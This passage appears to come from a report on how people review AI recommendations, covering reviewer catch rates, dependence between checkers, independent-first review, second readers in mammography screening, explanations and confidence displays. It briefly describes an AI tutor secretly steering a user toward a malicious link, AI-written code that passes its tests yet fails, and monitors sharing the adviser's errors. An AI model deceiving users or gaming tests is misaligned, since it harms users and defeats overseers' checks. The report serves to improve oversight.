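With a 10% chance of missing each error, the reviewers in the example would let through only 20 of the AI's 200 mistakes. But the 10% figure is too uncertain for an organisation to borrow. Swain and Guttmann say they had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors and from their own experience in weapons production. For a routine check without written material, they thought the true chance of missing an error could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

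The factory inspectors found between 30% and 90% of defects. They did worst when 1% or fewer of the items were defective, when they only watched, and when they had to look for several types of defect at once. Much review of AI advice happens under similar conditions. Its reviewers have also done far worse than the 10% figure implies. Most recently, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

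Swain and Guttmann had one relevant experiment on repeated checks. Experienced inspectors in an electronics plant found 45% of the defects in a first inspection and about 15% more in a second. If the inspections had been independent, the second would have found 45% of the remaining defects, or about 25% of the total. On a scale from independence to the second inspection finding nothing new, the result falls about 40% of the way along, between THERP's moderate and high levels of dependence. With that much dependence, 51 of the 80 errors in the example would get past a second reviewer. The inspectors knew that they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected later checkers in routine work to do worse. They advised analysts to give no credit for a third checker.

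All these estimates assume that the check takes place. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct tightness for a bolt and then watch the assembler apply it with a torque wrench. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler what the setting should be. The assembler tightened the bolt without looking at the meter and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed this check caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the failures tenfold.

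### Measuring dependence instead of assuming it

The equations have stayed the same for more than four decades. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, have now begun to replace the assumed fractions with measured ones. They treat dependence as a continuous scale from 0% to 100% and calculate it from counts of failures. Applied to two reviewers, their formula is:

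dependence = (s − p) / (1 − p)

Here s is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second reviewer also misses. If the second reviewer misses 56 of the 80 errors, s is 70%. With p at 40%, dependence is 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%, which is THERP's high level.

Yang and Park tried this with students who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated how often a student who failed the first action also failed the second. The estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above the 14% used in THERP for moderate dependence. Dependence tended to be lower when the two actions involved different parts of the display.

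These estimates are preliminary because each pair of actions was tested in only 12 to 16 trials, in which one or two students failed both actions. One estimate of 100% comes from a single student. The estimates are also probably too high. Yang and Park could not observe p, the probability that a student would fail an action without any influence from earlier actions, so they assumed it was 0.1%, a standard value from another method. Yet students failed some of these actions in a third of trials. For one pair, using that observed rate would lower the estimate from 53% to about 30%. The observed rate may partly reflect the influence of earlier actions, so the true value could lie in between.

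The experiment also concerns successive actions by one person, so the formula still applies to a reviewer who checks someone else's work, but the percentages do not. An organisation can measure p directly by having the second reviewer judge the same cases without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

### When the reviewer and the AI fail on the same cases

The AI's errors can be correlated with its first reviewer's, just as two reviewers' errors can be correlated with each other. A hospital whose doctors are right in 80% of cases can expect them to catch 80% of the AI's mistakes only if the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for doctors than the rest.

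The cases that an AI gets wrong are often harder than average for human reviewers too. Both doctors and AI have trouble with ambiguous or unusual cases, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from breast screening that lesions which radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. Training can add to the errors they share. An AI trained on X-rays labelled by radiologists also learns from the labels they got wrong. A rare disease that barely appears in the training data may also be one that few doctors have seen. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which two AI models have the same training material and blind spots. The chance that both miss an error then approaches the chance that a single model would miss it.

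People's errors usually overlap less than that with AI's. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to detect synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The correlation in which images they judged correctly was 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. When two judges have equal error rates, this correlation serves as the dependence percentage in Yang and Park's formula. Suppose a person and a model each misjudge 20% of images. With a correlation of 0.3, the person would misjudge 44% of the images that the model gets wrong, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. A second model with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.75 would misjudge 80% of them.

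The person and the AI may also lack the same information, as the Madrid physicians and their AI did. Chohlas-Wood simulated a system in which AI flags possible mistakes in food benefit cases and staff check the flags. The simulation assumes that the AI can't detect income from a job the applicant never disclosed, but that staff who check a case without a flag have a 50% chance of correcting every error in the part they examine, including undisclosed income. If staff have only the file the AI had, review will probably correct fewer errors than the simulation predicts.

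Shared failures can change the answer in the main example. Suppose the organisation measured its 60% catch rate by planting errors at random among easy and hard cases, but the AI's real mistakes are mostly in hard ones. If the overlap matches THERP's "high dependence" level, reviewers will miss 70% of the real mistakes, or 140 of the 200. Adding the 98 false overrides brings the total to 238 errors. The test results suggested that review would reduce errors from 200 to 178, but it would actually increase them.

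*Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes checking for this with a paired-error audit, in which a hospital records, for each case, whether the clinician was wrong and whether the AI was wrong. The proposal is still conceptual, and the hospital would have to repeat the audit whenever the AI changed. The audit also needs many cases where the correct answer is known. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, collecting 100 of its real mistakes takes about 5,000 cases.

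## Arranging the review: order, independence and second readers

An organisation whose reviewers miss too many errors may be able to catch more with the same reviewers by changing when they see the AI's answer, who settles disagreements, which cases they review, and how much time and authority they have.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

In independent-first review, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, then makes a final decision. It is one form of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for any step that makes people stop and think at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out. The hope is that reviewers who have already formed a view will compare it with the AI's, instead of starting from the AI's answer and adjusting it too little (anchoring).

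In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made the early case for using cognitive forcing with AI advice. They asked 199 people recruited online to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals. A simulated AI got this right for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its advice at once, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

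When the AI was wrong, participants answered 8% of the questions correctly if the advice appeared at once and 27% if they met one of the three obstacles. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Over all the meals, the two groups with AI did almost equally well (56% and 57%), so the obstacles probably caused about as many wrong answers when the AI was right as they prevented when it was wrong.

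Later researchers cite this experiment to support independent-first review, but Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three obstacles and found no significant differences between them. They also found that participants who were better at resisting wrong advice tended to like and trust the system less. An organisation that chooses its procedure by asking reviewers which they prefer may therefore choose a worse one.

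*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half the AI recommendations contained a deliberate error. When the advice was misleading, teachers who had answered first chose the right plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. Those who had answered first copied the whole misleading answer 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other group. With sound advice, the two groups were nearly equal, at 65.2% and 66.2%.

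Half of the advice in this experiment was wrong, which favours answering first. At face value, answering first gains 16.2 percentage points when the advice is wrong and loses 1.0 when it is right, so it breaks even when about 6% of the advice is wrong. The estimate of the loss is very uncertain, so the true break-even rate could be anywhere from zero to roughly 40%. An organisation whose AI is wrong 2% of the time therefore cannot count on fewer errors overall, although answering first may still be worthwhile if missed errors do much more harm than false overrides.

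### The heart-sound experiment

The strongest evidence against relying on independent-first review comes from Schlicker and colleagues. They asked 48 participants (18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians) to each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half classified each sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

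The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right on 90% of them in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy in that block equals the catch rate. That rate was 52% for participants who classified the sound first and 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

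As the AI deteriorated, the independent-first group's initial judgements of the sounds did not become less accurate, but their final answers did, because participants gave up correct initial answers. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell, although they had no reason to doubt them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgement more than they questioned the AI. Only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes in the system.

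The experiment does not show that independent-first review does harm. The 13-point difference in the last block comes from two groups of 24 people whose scores varied widely. The margin of error, calculated from the published spread, runs from about 2 points in favour of independent-first review to 27 points against. The two groups did about equally well on average across all four blocks.

The conditions were also unusual. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, and nobody could examine the patient or order another test. The AI went from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 cases, whereas a real fault might develop more slowly or affect only some patients. Since the blocks always came in the same order, tiredness may have contributed to the decline. The mismatched pictures in the last block may also have confused people as well as warned them.

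The result also does not refute Yan's. The trainee teachers could reread a written scenario and find the evidence that contradicted the AI, while the physicians had a faint sound to judge and an AI with an impressive record. Independent-first review may work better when the reviewer can go back to the evidence and use it to settle the question, though no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

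Independent-first review also records what each physician thought before seeing the AI's answer, which AI-first review cannot do. Suppose physicians alone are right about 75% of the heart sounds and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Their first answers would differ from the AI's in 30% of cases when the AI is 90% accurate, and in 75% when it is always wrong. Anyone counting the disagreements would soon notice the change, even if no single physician did. The organisation could then investigate the AI, or send disagreements to someone else instead of leaving each physician to resolve them.

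### Showing advice on request or only after a disagreement

Some systems hold back the advice in other ways. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them. People recruited online decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right for 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment they could press a key to see the AI's answer, but did so for only 27% of the pairs. They followed the advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. When they didn't ask, they made fewer mistakes on pairs the AI got wrong but more on pairs it got right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

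In another experiment, participants decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The table converts the published percentages into mistakes per 1,000 pairs.

| | Advice shown from the start | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person also wrong | 21 | 28 |
| AI right, person wrong | 56 | 40 |
| Total mistakes | 77 | 68 |

Showing the advice only after a disagreement led to slightly fewer mistakes than the 75 the AI would have made alone, but Kokje and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the two ways of showing advice. The improvement came from fewer false overrides. People caught fewer of the AI's errors, 62% instead of 72%, although independent-first review is supposed to help them catch more.

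In 19 of the 28 missed errors in the right-hand column, the person had made the same mistake as the AI. Because the two answers agreed, nothing prompted a second look. When the answers differed and the AI was wrong, people kept their right answer 84% of the time. A system that prompts a second look only when the answers differ therefore protects most right answers but misses shared errors. An organisation that uses such a system should also send a random sample of the agreed cases to another reviewer.

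People who have committed to an answer can still learn from the AI. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye read chest X-rays and then saw the AI's markings. When doctors had missed a subtle collapsed lung, the markings led them to order a CT scan in 211 of 339 cases. In the other 128, they ordered no scan even though the AI had marked the right place. All the AI's markings were correct, so the study does not show how often false ones would have led to unnecessary scans.

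The AI's answer should also be independent of the reviewer's, because a language model that sees the reviewer's answer may repeat it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the physicians pasted in their own diagnoses along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently first, but its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen any diagnoses. Some of this agreement is repetition, so it is weaker confirmation than a physician might assume. The software should run the AI on the case alone and add the reviewer's answer only when it compares the two.

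In the same trial, physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that chance could easily explain. They scored 75% before they saw any AI output. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% better, with a margin of error from about 1% to 16%. These decisions affect treatment most, so the result supports showing the AI's answer first for them. Part of that advantage may come from the echo, which gave the physicians who answered first a less independent opinion from the AI.

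### Second readers and who settles disagreements

Adding a second person doesn't make a review independent. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people who worked alone on a simulated flight. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong automated instruction that other instruments contradicted, and to miss an event the automation had not announced. Both crew members were looking at the same displays at the same time, and each may have assumed the other was checking.

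Hospitals have tried to solve this problem with independent double checks of medication, in which one nurse works out the dose and another works it out again without seeing the first result. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted two errors in simulated emergencies. Nurses who checked alone noticed a wrong vial 54% of the time, and pairs noticed it every time. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, nurses alone noticed 9% of the time and pairs 33%. The trial was small, but it suggests that a second person helps much more with an error visible on the label than with one that takes a calculation to find.

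In practice, double checks are often less independent than the rules require. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses in a children's hospital. In nearly all the double checks that hospital policy required, the first nurse told the second nurse something that could influence the result, for example by reading out the dose. Where policy required double-checking, it was not associated with fewer errors. The same would probably happen if a second reviewer of AI advice saw both the AI's answer and a colleague's approval.

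Breast screening has a more developed system. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently in Germany and many other countries. If necessary, a consensus conference or a third reader (an arbitrator) makes the decision. Arbitration matters because a second reviewer adds false overrides. The next table returns to the example of 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, with reviewers who catch 60% of errors and reject 1% of correct recommendations. It assumes that reviewers' errors are independent and that the arbitrator decides 90% of disagreements correctly.

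| Arrangement | AI errors missed | Right advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| Second reviewer checks what the first accepted | 32 | 195 | 227 |
| Two separate reviewers, with an arbitrator | 42 | 20 | 62 |

The arbitrator sees only about 290 cases, so a hospital can give this job to a senior specialist with plenty of time. Even an arbitrator who was right in only 60% of disagreements would bring the total down to about 149. But the arbitrator never sees the errors that both reviewers miss, which number 32 if the reviewers are independent and 56 under THERP's "high dependence" level.

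Double reading is expensive and many countries are short of radiologists, so several programmes have tried replacing one of the two radiologists with an AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, describes a Swedish trial in which one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (4% more, with a margin of error from 0% to 9%).

Much then depends on the arbitrator. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this with the records of 50,000 women from two British centres. Twenty-two readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it, following their normal practice. Replacing the second reader with AI gave results no more than 5 percentage points worse than those of two human readers, and saved work. The arbitrators overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled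 it on some women whose cancer was found later, between screenings or at the next one. An arbitrator who cannot see what the AI has detected has little reason to accept its finding, and that depends partly on what the system shows.

The British GEMINI study placed the AI after the human readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* explains that two readers, and a third if they disagreed, decided without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended recall, two or three senior readers looked again. This order keeps the AI from anchoring the first decision and uses it only to look for missed cancers. But it saves no reading time and cannot correct an unnecessary recall.

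### Changing who reads what

The largest experiment on how to arrange review is a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. For the other half, an AI first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

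*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. If the workload figure counts only first and second readings, about one in nine mammograms screened with AI had two readers. Epocrates, a clinical reference service, reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

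The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Chance could explain this difference. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Doctors might otherwise have found the remaining extra cancers at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

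In the trial, the AI both decided how many people read each mammogram and gave the radiologists decision support, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the new division of labour. A cancer that the AI scored too low also had one reader instead of two. The trial shows that, with this AI and these radiologists, this loss was small enough for the whole programme to do at least as well.

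### Reviewing every case or only some

Many organisations have far too few reviewers to study every recommendation properly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes this shortage at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. If a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which the court grants without a contest if the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Court staff review up to 30,000 of these requests a year. Each request has about 55 pages and more than a dozen requirements to verify, and staff attorneys spend about four minutes on it.

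The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4%, a major defect, such as the debt being too old, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the amount should have been lower, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment was granted.

They then built an assistant that recommends whether each requirement is satisfied and quotes the relevant passages of the file. In an experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and took 26% less time. The gains were largest for tasks that consisted of searching through documents. For example, those with the assistant made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt. They accepted some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them.

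These students reviewed every requirement. The assistant also flags doubtful cases, so a court could use the flags to choose which cases to review carefully. The experiment did not test this, but we can make a rough comparison from its numbers. Reviewing 30,000 cases at four minutes each would take 2,000 hours. At ten minutes per case, the limit in the experiment, reviewers could cover 12,000 cases in the same time, or 40% of the total.

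Students without the assistant rejected 8 of 11 cases with a major defect, or 73%. If the court reviewed a random 40% of its cases as well as the students did, it would catch about 29% of major defects. If the flags put 80% of the cases with major defects into the reviewed group, it would catch 58%. Under the existing system, the court rejected none of 92 sampled requests, although 6 had major defects. With only six such cases, the true catch rate could be as high as about 40%, but selective review could clearly do better if the flags are good.

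The weakness is that the 18,000 unreviewed cases would include the assistant's misses, because it does not flag a case it wrongly classifies as sound. The same problem arises whenever an organisation escalates only the cases in which the AI reports low confidence. This can catch errors the AI marks as uncertain, but an AI stethoscope that cannot detect murmurs in cats will not report low confidence when it misses one. Reviewers should therefore also receive a random sample of unflagged cases, without being told which ones they are.

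Selecting cases for review by the harm an error would cause does not depend on the AI's ability to detect its own mistakes. A court could review every judgment above a certain amount, and a navy could review every recommendation to board a foreign ship. If an organisation has a reasonable estimate of how often each type of case goes wrong, it can multiply that rate by the harm to rank cases for review. For a $20,000 judgment with a 1% chance of error, the expected loss is $200, while for a $1,000 judgment with a 10% chance of error, it is $100. The court should review the larger judgment first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

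### Time, authority and the signs of failing review

Reviewers need enough time to reach the evidence, and the procedure must specify what happens when time runs out. In the default judgment experiment, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied after ten minutes. That rule is convenient in an experiment, but in a court it would approve requirements because the reviewer ran out of time. An unfinished case should stay open or go to somebody else. Reviewers also need the authority to hold a case without first proving that the AI is wrong, because they often have good reason to doubt its recommendation before they know the right answer.

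Very short review times are the easiest warning sign to measure. Four minutes for 55 pages leaves under five seconds per page, so the court's staff could not have read the files in full. A fast review can still be a good one, since an experienced reader may need only a glance at a simple image. It is a bad sign if reviewers spend no longer on difficult cases than on easy ones, or approve cases without opening the documents.

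Another sign is that reviewers almost never reject anything. In the example with 200 wrong recommendations in 10,000, reviewers would correctly reject 120 and wrongly reject 98, or about 2.2% of the total. A reviewer who has seen 500 recommendations should therefore have rejected about 11. If they have rejected none, either the AI is much better than the organisation thought or the reviewer has stopped checking. In Los Angeles, the audit showed that staff had stopped checking. They missed all six major defects, which would happen only about once in 64 times if they had an even chance of noticing each one.

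Reviewers may also replace the evidence with something easier to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee AI agents that write code. The developers found the code difficult to review and aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although AI-written code can pass its tests and still not work. Developers also did some oversight before there was any code to review, by setting limits for the agent or agreeing on a plan with it. Most of the 17 worked at the same large technology company, so developers elsewhere may work differently.

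The most serious warning sign is that reviewers cannot obtain the underlying evidence. An officer who receives an intelligence report about a cargo without the intercepts behind it can check the spelling and the logic, but not whether the description of the cargo is true. More time or a second officer with the same report will not help. The organisation has to provide access to the sources or give the review to somebody who already has it.

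## Choosing what to show the reviewer

Even reviewers who can look up the evidence rely mostly on what the software shows them. Alongside the recommendation, it can display the source evidence, the system's confidence, an explanation, a second model's opinion, a critique, or arguments for opposing answers. Any of these helps reviewers catch errors only if it looks different when the recommendation is wrong and they can notice the difference in the time they have. A passage from a patient's record can meet both conditions, because it either supports the recommendation or doesn't. A fluent explanation often doesn't meet them, because a language model can write one for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one.

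### Explanations

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty AI. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an explanation with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

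For medical images, the explanation is often a heat map of the areas that most influenced the AI's output. The map doesn't show whether the AI interpreted those areas correctly. A map that highlights the lungs looks reasonable whether the AI has correctly identified pneumonia or mislabeled fluid from heart failure as pneumonia. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point increase from adding the heat map could be due to chance.

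Language models can write out their reasoning, which gives the reviewer more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 published cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The step-by-step argument raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI (margin of error 5 to 19). The diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but chance could explain both increases.

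Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the AI's errors, but their data support this only weakly. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. In the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. When GPT-4 was wrong, the reasoning did not visibly help radiologists catch the error. They gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the bare diagnosis.

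The list of five may have made it worse. When the first diagnosis listed was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. The cases GPT-4 got wrong differed between formats, which may explain part of the gap. But Spitzer and colleagues also suggest, plausibly, that physicians are less likely to think of a sixth possibility because a list of five looks complete.

### Two answers, or part of the question

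Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a list of only two answers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They recruited people online to answer 122 questions on which a language model, GPT-5-mini, had reported low confidence. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. For others, the model split each question into subtasks, left the ones it was unsure of to the participant, and combined all the partial answers into a final one.

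| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People shown the AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People given subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which is within the margin of error, and participants still adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time. They also tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

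The subtasks did not show this lopsided pattern, because they brought no measurable gain in either column. They seemed to help with questions that required looking up several separate facts. On the deception questions, every final answer was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An organisation that divides up a review should have a person write the subtasks, or at least make sure the original question is among them.

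Xu and colleagues attribute their results to the effort that checking takes. A suggested answer helped when it made checking easier, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. On tedious questions, people used it to skip the careful work they might have done alone.

The best use of AI may be to find the evidence and leave the verdict to the reviewer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people fact-checking AI-written text. They relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust was more appropriate. But the AI still chooses which evidence to show and may leave out the page that contradicts its answer, so reviewers also need to be able to search the file themselves.

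### Confidence displays and warnings

Showing reviewers the AI's confidence can help only if the AI is usually less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that this varied greatly with the task. On a mixed set of questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 80% of the time. On the deception questions, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. Rescaling cannot make these scores useful, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

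General warnings can make people follow good advice less as well as bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, asked 400 people to answer difficult logic questions and estimate how many objects were in photographs of jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some received hints instead of an answer. These measures reduced overreliance, but mostly because people followed all advice less. Only the disclaimer made people better at choosing when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions.

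In the main example, where an AI gives 200 wrong recommendations in 10,000, suppose a disclaimer raises the catch rate from 60% to 70% and the false override rate from 1% to 2%. The disclaimer would prevent 20 errors but add 98, because reviewers would override more correct recommendations.

A prompt may work better if it directs reviewers to a particular weakness. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before they reviewed the resulting draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance without adding mental effort. For example, a plan to summarise product reviews might assume that every review is genuine. Questions about what would happen if a step changed worked less well, although participants found them more helpful.

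### The traffic-light trial

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result for a warning display. Seventy-two physicians trained to use AI each worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations, while the other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation.

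According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the traffic light was based on three models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians who saw the two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The score combined the final diagnosis with the quality of the reasoning and the proposed next steps, so it does not measure how often physicians caught wrong recommendations. All the physicians in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial provides no evidence that showing only the stated accuracy or only the traffic light would work.

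Half of the recommendations were wrong, so physicians who became more suspicious of everything might also have scored higher. The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, had also given the advice, and it is less likely to detect its own mistakes than errors that a researcher has added to its answers.

### Second models that share the error

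The two other raters may share the adviser's mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or architecture, or were individually accurate. Replacing a weak checking model with a stronger one may therefore make the checker's errors more like the adviser's.

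A different type of model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and another class of models, called decision models, score work against written criteria. The language models made nearly all the same confident errors as one decision model, even when told to avoid the misreadings that the decision model's developer had warned about. Human raters, who sometimes disagreed, set the scores treated as correct, so some of these shared errors may be mistakes in those scores.

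Software can detect some errors without knowing the right answer. If a model accepts both a claim and its opposite, for example, it must be wrong about one of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this method fails when several models share an internally consistent error, because there is no contradiction to find. If two chatbots read the same forged manifest, both may describe the cargo as machine parts, so their agreement is not evidence of what is on the ship.

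Such a checker can do harm if reviewers relax when it shows no red light. Suppose the reviewers in the main example, who catch 60% of errors unaided, catch 80% of the errors it marks with a red light but only 30% of the rest.

| Wrong recommendations marked red | Caught with a red light | Caught without one | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traffic light | – | – | 120 of 200 |
| 140 of 200 | 112 | 18 | 130 of 200 |
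| 120 of 200 | 96 | 24 | 120 of 200 |
| 80 of 200 | 64 | 36 | 100 of 200 |

On these assumptions, the light has to mark more than 60% of the errors before reviewers catch more than they did without it. An organisation should measure the share of errors it marks using the AI's real past mistakes, since planted ones will probably make the checker look better than it is. It should also count how often the light marks correct advice. If 10% of the 9,800 correct recommendations were marked red, there would be 980 false alarms, and reviewers might soon ignore the light.

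Showing reviewers only the checker's objections, never its approval, is one way to avoid making them complacent. Even then, some reviewers will learn to take the lack of an objection as a good sign.

### AI critics

A critique can be more useful than a score because it gives the reviewer specific claims to check, but the critic needs access to the evidence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) used one language model to look for problems in another AI's reviews of conference papers, and researchers then inspected the flagged reviews. The critic did not receive the papers, so it could notice a careless or inconsistent review but could not check what the review said about a paper against the paper itself.

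*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) argues for judging each criticism separately, by whether it is correct, important and supported by enough evidence. Two reviews can reach similar overall scores for different reasons. A display can do the same by listing each objection next to the passage that supports it, so the reviewer can dismiss a bad objection without dismissing the rest.

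People miss many of an AI critic's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking three AI agents' assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those where it missed something.

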